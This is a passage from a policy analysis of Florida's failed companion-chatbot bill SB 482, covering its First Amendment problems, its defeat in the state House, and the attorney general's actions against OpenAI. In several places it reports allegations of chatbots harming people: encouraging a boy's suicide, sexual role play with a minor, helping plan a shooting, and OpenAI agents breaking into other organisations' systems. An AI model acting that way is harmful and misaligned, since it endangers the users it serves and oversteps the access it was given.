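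- On 3 June 2025, a date given by NetChoice, Judge Mark Walker in Tallahassee granted a preliminary injunction.
- On 25 November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, suspended the injunction by 2–1 while it heard the state's appeal. Calvert (2026), in *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*, describes the split.
- On 14 October 2026, the Eleventh Circuit overturned the injunction by 3–0, according to The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026).

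Florida can therefore enforce HB 3 while the lawsuit continues in Tallahassee, where the trade groups can still try to prove the law invalid. They have also argued that it is too vague and that federal law preempts it, but they did not ask for the injunction on those grounds. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reports that the Eleventh Circuit also lifted an injunction against Georgia's age-check law for social media the day after the Florida ruling.

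The Eleventh Circuit upheld HB 3 mainly because it considered the law content-neutral. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026). Branch had reasoned in November that features such as infinite scrolling keep children online whatever they are looking at. This distinguishes HB 3 from the law in *Brown*, which applied only to violent games.

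SB 482 borrowed much of HB 3's structure, but not the parts that helped it most in court.

| | HB 3 | SB 482 (February text) |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | Banned under 14, consent at 14 and 15 | Consent at every age under 18 |
| Products | Social media with algorithms and an addictive feature, such as infinite scrolling or autoplay | Chatbots with a memory, unprompted emotional questions and a continuing personal dialogue |
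| Evidence of heavy use | At least 10% of daily users under 16 average two hours or more a day | None required |
| Exemptions that depend on topic | None | Chatbots in games and theme parks, if they avoid mental health, self-harm and material harmful to minors |

The exemption for games was the most serious problem. If a video-game character talked to a child about dragons, the maker did not need a parent's consent. If the same character talked about depression, the maker could have lost the exemption and needed consent. The law would then have been content-based, because whether it applied depended on the topic. The main definition raised a similar problem because it covered chatbots that ask "emotion-based" questions. Florida could reasonably have answered that such questions are a technique for keeping users engaged, much like autoplay, but that answer does not explain the exemption's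 list of topics.

Under strict scrutiny, *Brown* suggests that Florida would have needed evidence that companion chatbots cause harm. The surveys by Common Sense Media and Pew would not have been enough, because they measure how often teenagers use chatbots and how they feel about them. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would have had a fair chance of winning. Its case would have been weaker because the bill had no threshold for heavy use, so a chatbot that children used for five minutes a week would have needed the same consent as one they used all evening. The consent requirement was also harder to justify for 17-year-olds than for children under 14, the main focus of HB 3.

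SB 482 was easier to defend than HB 3 in two respects, because it banned no one whose parents agreed and required no age check. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, who dissented in November, called HB 3 a "categorical ban on speech" for minors and objected that it forced adults to identify themselves (WUSF, 2025). Neither complaint fits SB 482 well. Leaving out an age check made the bill less protective of children but safer in court, and a legislature that adds one should expect adults to challenge it too.

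Judges elsewhere have been less receptive to consent rules. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a social media law requiring age checks and parental consent while a lawsuit against it continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. In December a federal judge in Texas blocked a law requiring age checks in app stores after CCIA and a group of students sued, and the state appealed the same day, according to the National Law Review. The Eleventh Circuit's decisions carry more weight in Florida, but the Supreme Court could overrule them.

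To benefit from the HB 3 rulings, a drafter should define the covered products by their features and measured use and remove every reference to what the chatbot may discuss.

### The hourly notices

The bot notice stated a fact that nobody seriously disputes, and the company could choose the wording. A notice at the start of a conversation would probably pass the *Zauderer* test because it prevents a common mistake.

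The hourly repetition is harder to defend for adult users, because it does little to prevent deception after the first notice, and Florida had no evidence that it prevents emotional attachment. The companies could cite *NIFLA* to argue that the repetition is too burdensome, particularly for an app that would have to interrupt its interactive stories every hour. They could also argue that *Zauderer* concerned advertising, and that a conversation with a fictional character is not an advertisement. If a court agreed, it might apply strict scrutiny even to the first notice.

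Courts do not automatically block disclosure rules for AI companies. In March 2026 a judge refused xAI's request to suspend a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The judge found that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). A company challenging Florida's notice would need to show how the interruptions harm it and its users.

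The break reminder for minors raised a different problem because "take a break" is advice rather than fact. The nearest comparison is a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about their platforms' health effects. Judge William J. Martínez blocked it in November 2025 as a probable First Amendment violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The law required regular pop-up notifications, as Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025) reported, so it also resembled SB 482 in form.

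NetChoice has since challenged social media warning labels in two larger states. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* describes the California suit. In the New York case, filed on 13 November 2026, the group objects to "state-scripted" warnings that discourage people from using a website (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

Florida's reminder was milder than any of these, because it made no claim about health and used no official script. Still, a company that wants children to keep talking would have had to advise them to stop, and a judge who followed the Colorado ruling might have blocked that half of the message. A drafter could avoid the dispute by requiring a factual statement instead, such as "You have been chatting for two hours", which also gives the child a reason to stop.

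### Keeping harmful material out of replies

Companion platforms would have had to take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots from producing or sharing "material harmful to minors". This duty is content-based, but it was easier to defend under the First Amendment than the consent rule because the term is narrow.

The Florida Senate's February text took its definition of "material harmful to minors" from section 501.1737 of the Florida Statutes, which requires age checks on pornography sites. The definition covers material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. The Supreme Court has let states keep such material from children since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), even when adults have a right to it.

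*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) strengthened the states' position. Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that a state may require proof of age to keep children from material they have no right to see, and that the burden on adults was incidental. SB 482 burdened adults less, because its duty applied only to accounts held by minors.

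*Paxton* would not have helped Florida defend its consent rule, because most of what a companion chatbot writes is not sexual, and children have a right to read it.

However, the narrow definition of "material harmful to minors" would have excluded a chatbot's replies encouraging a boy to kill himself or to stop eating, because those replies are not sexual. The duty would have covered the sexual role play that Megan Garcia described to the United States Senate, but not the conversations about suicide.

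A legislature that wants the bill to cover suicide has to write the rule carefully. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. The defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged strangers to kill themselves. A rule limited to companion chatbots and known minors would have a better chance than Minnesota's ban on encouragement, because it would protect children without restricting discussions among adults. It should prohibit chatbots from encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it, but still let them discuss the topic so that a child can ask for help.

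The duty was also flawed because its definition judges material "as a whole". That works for a film or a novel, but a chatbot's output has no obvious whole. One obscene sentence in a year of conversation might meet the definition by itself, or it might be outweighed by thousands of harmless ones.

The other fault was a clause that also required measures against "encouraging" a minor to engage in conduct described in harmful material, which is mostly sexual. If a 17-year-old asked whether she was ready to sleep with her boyfriend, a cautious company might treat a calm reply that left the decision to her as encouragement. Such a reply is not obscene, so neither *Ginsberg* nor *Paxton* covers it, and the clause would have faced strict scrutiny. Limiting the clause to replies that solicit sexual conduct or sexual images from a minor would have kept the useful part.

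### Over-filtering, monitoring and the state's reply

In its January letter to senators, CCIA argued that teenagers have a constitutional right to information and that the bill would push websites to "over-filter or over-monitor" speech. It also complained that the bill offered no narrowly tailored standards or workable safe harbours, which are steps a company can take to guarantee that it complies.

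The concern about filtering is sound in principle. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Under that rule, a bookseller would sell only the books he had read, and his customers would lose access to the rest. A chatbot company afraid of a $50,000 penalty might likewise block every question about contraception or sexual assault.

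But SB 482 had the protection missing in *Smith*, because the state could punish only knowing or reckless violations of the rules for minors. CCIA had a stronger argument when it asked for a safe harbour. Under the February text, evidence of good safety controls did not guarantee a company protection from liability, so a cautious company would still have filtered too much.

Monitoring is a harder problem because alerts need software that reads a child's messages, and a teenager who expects a parent to read them too may write less freely. No close precedent settles whether that burden on speech is too great. Florida could have pointed out that parents already have authority over what their children read, and that *Brown* allows the state to support that authority. The state's position is strong for alerts and time limits, which parents can use or ignore, but weaker for full transcripts, because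 a summary or an alert would often protect the child and reveal much less.

Florida would probably have replied to all these objections that the bill regulates contracts and products, not speech. The bill's wording supported that argument by stating that a platform has "entered into a contract" when it lets a minor hold an account. The attorney general had made the same argument for HB 3, which he said only stops platforms from "contracting with certain children".

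That argument has already failed once. In the November order that otherwise favoured Florida, Branch held that HB 3 does affect speech, because it determines who may speak and read on certain platforms. A child who cannot open an account is shut out whether or not the law calls the account a contract. Florida won because the court considered HB 3 content-neutral, so the contract clause in SB 482 would probably have added little to the state's defence.

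The argument about product design has had mixed results. In August 2026, a federal judge in California again declined to block a law that requires parental consent before companies show children algorithmic feeds, and told Meta, Google and TikTok that such algorithms are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that in December 2025 an Arkansas judge blocked a ban on platform features that companies know can cause harm, because the ban prohibited too much protected speech.

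The argument works better for some chatbot features than for others. Daily login rewards and late-night notifications are design choices that a state can regulate without examining the conversation. But a rule about what a chatbot writes regulates words, even if engineers produced them by adjusting a model.

### The strongest and weakest provisions

The safest rule was probably the duty to close a minor's account when the child or a consenting parent asks. HB 3 has a similar duty, which CCIA and NetChoice did not oppose, though they challenged the rest of that law. The duty silences nobody, since it applies only after the child has chosen to leave or a parent has decided for them. The initial bot notice and the duty to keep obscene material from known minors were the next safest, because each rests on a Supreme Court decision that favours the state.

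The clause on "encouraging" sexual conduct was the weakest under the First Amendment, followed by the advice to take a break and the hourly repetition for adults. Courts could have struck down all three without much harm to children. The consent rule mattered most, and whether it would survive depended largely on a few words about permitted topics in an exemption for games.

If a court had found only those words invalid, it would have had to choose between removing the list of topics and removing the whole exemption. Removing the list would have exempted more game characters from the consent rule, including some that discuss self-harm with children. Without the exemption, game characters that met the companion test would have needed a parent's consent even if they only ever talked about the game. The official title of the February text mentions no severability clause, which normally keeps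 the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down part of it. Florida courts can save the rest without one, but they have to guess what legislators would have wanted. A drafter who keeps a doubtful exemption should state in the bill what happens if a court strikes it down.

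## Getting the bill through both chambers

After the January hearing, the Appropriations Committee approved Leek's rewritten version of SB 482 18–0 on 18 February, and the full Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March. The bill died in the House on 13 March without a vote there.

Two senators voted against the bill, Republicans Don Gaetz of Niceville and Erin Grall of Vero Beach, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026). Grall had just lost a dispute over AI tools in schools, so at least one opponent wanted a stricter law.

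HB 1395, the identical House bill, was in trouble long before the Senate voted. It had to clear four committees, twice as many as SB 482 faced in the Senate, and WUSF reports that it appeared before none of them. By 4 March, the regular session had little more than a week left.

### Why Perez refused

House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican, gave much the same reason whenever reporters asked. On 4 March he said that the federal government should handle AI, with any policy passed nationally rather than state by state. He was confident that the White House would act "at the right time" to protect children.

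He repeated the argument in an April television interview. WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither Trump's order nor the federal legislation then under discussion contained a mandate for states to produce "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence". Later that month he called AI a national security concern and said he expected Congress to deal with it "soon", according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis' artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). He added that DeSantis was "not wrong" to want to protect children.

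Florida was legally free to write its own AI rules without a federal mandate, and Congress has not yet acted as Speaker Perez expected, though he could reasonably prefer a single national rule.

The House did support some state regulation of AI. In the same regular session, the Legislature passed a measure that, among other things, makes companies building very large data centres pay for their own electricity and water. The exception in Trump's order covers both data centres and child safety. Perez could have answered that power and water are local matters, whereas a chatbot works the same way in every state. That distinction is fair, but the order does not make it.

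The Trump administration also contacted Perez about the bill, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*, repeated this in March and described the contact as a talk about the bill. By April, WLRN was reporting that the administration had tried to discourage the bill. Neither Caputo nor WLRN quotes the conversation, so their accounts don't show whether the White House changed Perez's mind or he already agreed.

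### What reporters inferred

Reporters offered another explanation, which Perez did not give. Caputo called the bill a casualty of tension between the House and Senate, which was so bad that state budget talks had hardly progressed. The Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* put more weight on the feud between Perez and Governor DeSantis. For most of DeSantis's time in office, the Legislature had done what he asked with little resistance. Perez wanted the House to be more independent, and the two men had quarrelled since Perez became speaker.

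The feud between Perez and DeSantis probably mattered. The House also refused to pass DeSantis's bill to widen exemptions from school vaccine requirements, and Perez's objection to that bill had nothing to do with Washington. He said he was uncomfortable loosening rules that had worked for decades. But Perez might still have refused to pass SB 482 for a governor he liked, because his stated position on AI matched the president's, which was reason enough for a Republican speaker to hold it.

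### DeSantis's "Big Tech" charge

DeSantis accused House Republicans of siding with the "Big Tech cartel" and wrote that it would be interesting to watch them campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts". An hour before the special session opened on 28 April, he released a 30-second video about chatbots that groom children or coach them to suicide. The video called technology billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and asked whether lawmakers would vote for them.

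The charge is partly true. Technology companies benefited from the House's refusal, and their trade group CCIA had opposed the bill since January. But that doesn't show the industry caused the refusal, and DeSantis offered no evidence in his posts or video that Perez had acted to help the companies.

The clearest payment in the reporting went to Byron Donalds, the Republican favourite to succeed DeSantis. In March, according to WLRN, one of the country's largest pro-AI super PACs (political groups that can raise unlimited sums) gave him $5 million. Less than three months later Donalds said that states should lead on AI rules, so the money did not stop him from publicly disagreeing with Trump.

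Representative Anna Eskamani, a Democrat from Orlando, supported state rules because she thought the federal government would not act, partly due to the influence of technology companies and the White House. Her argument directly counters Perez's position, which depended on Congress acting. The Epstein video did not address that position, and comparing the doubters' side to a child abuser did not help a governor who needed votes from his own party. Grall called it "despicable" that advertising for the bill portrayed its opponents as Epstein sympathisers.

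### The special session

DeSantis had already called a special session for April to redraw Florida's congressional districts. On 15 April, he issued a proclamation that rescheduled the session for 28 April to 1 May and added two subjects (Florida Executive Office of the Governor, 2026). One was "medical freedom", which included the vaccine exemptions. The other was protection from the dangers of AI, including an AI Bill of Rights and any public records exemptions that investigations of AI harms might need.

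Senator Jason Brodeur, a Republican from Lake Mary and the Senate's president pro tempore, refiled Leek's bill as SB 2-D. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) quotes him telling senators that AI "may be new, but this bill is not". He described the bill as based on ordinary principles, such as that parents should know what their children use and companies should not carelessly sell personal information.

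Perez blocked the bill before the Senate voted on it. Minutes after opening the House on 28 April, he told members that none of them had filed a bill on AI or vaccines before the session began, so the House would not take up either subject. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026) reports that he planned a vote on the congressional map for the next day and told members they could go home afterward.

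The Senate passed SB 2-D anyway, by 37 votes to 1. It also passed a companion bill, SB 4-D, by 33 to 4, to keep certain enforcement records confidential. Grall, who cast the only vote against SB 2-D, objected that parents had to opt their children out of school AI tools and, according to WLRN, that the bill gave people no right to sue. The second objection was true only of adults, because the bill gave children a right to sue.

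The lack of a House bill explains very little, although Perez was correct that no member had filed one and DeSantis complained about it too. The House could have voted on SB 2-D once the Senate sent it over. In the regular session the House did have its own bill, HB 1395, and it still got no hearing. The missing bill gave Perez a convenient procedural reason for a decision he had already made on other grounds.

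The Senate did not make it harder for Perez to refuse. It sent back a bill the House had ignored seven weeks earlier and conceded nothing to his wish for a national rule. Senators could have offered only the rules on children's accounts, set to expire once Congress passed something at least as strong. Perez might have refused that too, since he objected to state action in general, but he would have had to explain why children should wait for Congress. Adding vaccines to the same special session call did not help either. The Senate had passed the vaccine bill by only 23–15 in the regular session and put it off again in April, and Perez could dismiss both subjects in a single announcement.

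### How a speaker can stop a popular bill

The Florida constitution does not require either house to vote on a bill, and each house makes its own rules. In the House, the speaker appoints the committee chairs, decides which committees a bill must clear and largely controls what reaches the floor. If the chairs do not schedule a bill, it gets no hearing, and no member has to vote against it.

The House Speaker has the same control over bills from the Senate. When the Senate passes a bill, it sends the House a formal message, and the House must take up the bill before members can debate it. The House never took up SB 482, so the bill "Died in Messages." House members can try to suspend the rules and force a bill forward, but this normally takes two-thirds of those voting, and they would be defying the Speaker, who decides what happens to their own bills.

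A governor can call legislators into a special session but cannot make them vote on any item on the agenda. The constitutional provision that DeSantis cited in his proclamation only limits what they may consider.

DeSantis's remaining option was to bargain. A Florida governor can veto bills and individual spending items, which normally gives legislators a reason to cooperate. But DeSantis was due to leave office in January 2027, and the Miami Herald read the refusal as a sign of how little leverage he had left. He had even less to bargain with in the special session. According to Bloomberg Government's *Florida House Only Addressing Redistricting in Special Session* (2026), the House went ahead with a congressional map that he had proposed himself, so he could hardly threaten to veto it.

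The Senate's large majorities could not overcome any of this. A House committee chair willing to hold a hearing would have helped a sponsor more than another ten Senate votes. Senators' support for the details may also have been weaker than the vote totals suggest. By the time they voted on SB 2-D, Perez had announced that the House would not consider it. A senator with doubts about the data rule could vote yes and please the governor, confident that the rule would never take effect.

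### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

While the bill was stuck, Attorney General James Uthmeier used existing Florida laws. In April he opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have interacted with the man suspected of the Florida State University shooting. The investigation grew out of an earlier inquiry into the company, as Rohrer (2026) explains in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

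On 1 June Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleged that the company had "knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT" while concealing serious risks, and that the chatbot had given children dangerous responses about self-harm, violence and planning crimes. He said Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). The case moved to federal court, but a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

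Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what he wants the court to order. OpenAI would have to stop:

- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT;
- collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent and other safeguards;
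- misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The motion also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of "I". No ruling on it appears to have come by early December.

For teenagers, the motion is stricter than SB 482 was. The bill relied on parental consent, and probably did not require even that for ChatGPT. The injunction would keep a 16-year-old off ChatGPT even if she used it only for chemistry homework and both parents approved. A judge who took seriously the Supreme Court's decisions on minors' access to speech would probably want a narrower injunction.

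The request about new models goes even further, because it would let a Florida county court decide how a California company develops products for the whole world. Uthmeier's lawyers cite incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and argue that the company has publicly endorsed restraint. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers write in the motion. But a company can ask for rules that bind all its competitors without agreeing to an order that binds only itself. The claims about marketing to children and about data from those under 13 look stronger, since they concern conduct in Florida and resemble ordinary consumer protection cases.

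Victims have sued as well. In August, a survivor of the university shooting filed a federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). These lawsuits can proceed without a House vote. But even if Uthmeier won completely, the ruling would bind only OpenAI, and the maker of a small companion app would still have no parental consent rule to follow.

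### Criminal penalties for companies

On 8 September Uthmeier called for a law that would punish companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Mark Glass, who heads the state police agency, joined him, as WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026) reports. The proposal would cover companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. According to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), they could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of their activity in Florida.

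| | SB 482 | Suit against OpenAI | Criminal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any that met the bill's definitions | OpenAI | Those with "practical control" of a chatbot |
| What the state must show | A missing consent, notice or safeguard | Conduct that existing law forbids | A chatbot's part in a crime |
| Main consequence | Penalties of up to $50,000 per violation | Court orders | Fines, payments to victims, a monitor or suspension |
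| Position in early December 2026 | Dead | Before a state court | Announced in September |

The proposed law on chatbots that abet crimes could cover some of the worst conduct that SB 482 did not, such as replies that encourage a child's suicide. Florida already treats deliberately assisting a suicide as manslaughter, so the law might apply to a chatbot that gave a child instructions. But it would apply only after the harm, whereas a consent rule or a time limit might prevent the harm.

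Whoever drafts the law will have to decide what a company must have known to be guilty. Most serious crimes require intent or at least recklessness, and a chatbot has no state of mind that a court recognises. If prosecutors have to prove that managers knew the chatbot was helping people commit crimes and did nothing, few companies will be convicted, but those convictions will be fair. If one bad reply is enough, a company could be convicted because a user tricked its chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock.

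"Practical control" also needs a definition. If a start-up builds a companion on another company's model, the start-up may control the deployment and safety settings while the other company controls the training. If the law requires control over all four matters, both firms might escape prosecution. If control over one is enough, prosecutors could charge both, including a firm that could not fix the fault.

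### Prospects for 2027

The next regular session opens on 2 March 2027. SB 482 does not carry over, so a sponsor would have to file a new bill and take it through committees in both chambers again. News reports up to early December mention no successor, though a member may have filed one that went unreported.

The largest change is in the House. Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, became speaker on 17 November. In April he had stood beside Perez and agreed that Washington should lead. WGCU quotes Garrison as expressing the "hope and expectation" that day that the federal government would pass something, but the Miami Herald attributes those words to Perez, along with a condition that if Congress failed, "the state's got to do what we have to do". Either way, the House's leaders had left open the possibility of acting later.

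In his first speech as speaker, Garrison urged members to treat AI as urgent after the House had deferred to the federal government for two years, according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026). He also announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee, which will examine AI and oversee the state's technology services. The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026) quotes him asking members, "Are we AI's tool or is it ours?"

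A new committee gives an AI bill an obvious place to start in the House, which HB 1395 lacked. But the danger Garrison described was AI that improves itself until people can no longer understand or control it. A committee worried about that may produce a bill that does nothing about teenagers' attachment to companion chatbots.

The new Senate president, Jim Boyd, a Republican from Bradenton, made the cost of living his main subject. He and Garrison also included AI among their priorities for the next two years, according to Soule (2026) in *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more*. The Senate has passed this bill twice, so Boyd would need a reason to stop it. Kam (2026) reports in *Facing headwinds, Florida GOP leaders prepare for a legislative reset* that he and Garrison have promised to work closely together, which would remove one of the obstacles that reporters saw in March.

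Byron Donalds won the election for governor in November by 50% to 48.7% and takes office in January. He made his clearest statement on AI on 1 June, when he described a "slight disagreement" with Trump and said that states "do need to lead" in setting a regulatory framework. He complained that it was very hard to get good policy through Congress, where he was then serving. He has not made AI a theme since winning, and the agenda he gave Commander covers affordability, young people and economic opportunity but not AI (*Byron Donalds' Florida Transition Team Picks Ahead of Governor Inauguration*, 2026). He would probably sign a child-safety bill, but he seems unlikely to fight for one as DeSantis did.

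Democrats could help in the House, where they now hold 50 of the 120 seats. Their leader, Christine Hunschofsky, sponsored HB 659. A new bill that combined her crisis-line referrals with Leek's parental controls would be better than either original and would let both parties share the credit.

Time may be the scarcest resource, because legislators also face a special session on Amendment 3, a voter-approved property tax cut that will cost local governments an estimated $12 billion. Garrison calls it the biggest fiscal challenge in a generation. House leaders have also proposed earlier filing deadlines and a rule that would let members rewrite and pass a bill on the same day. A sponsor should therefore file in the House early and ask Garrison for a hearing before the Senate votes. The same-day rule would make it easier to fix a bill late, but opponents could also use it to add an exemption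 that few members had time to read.
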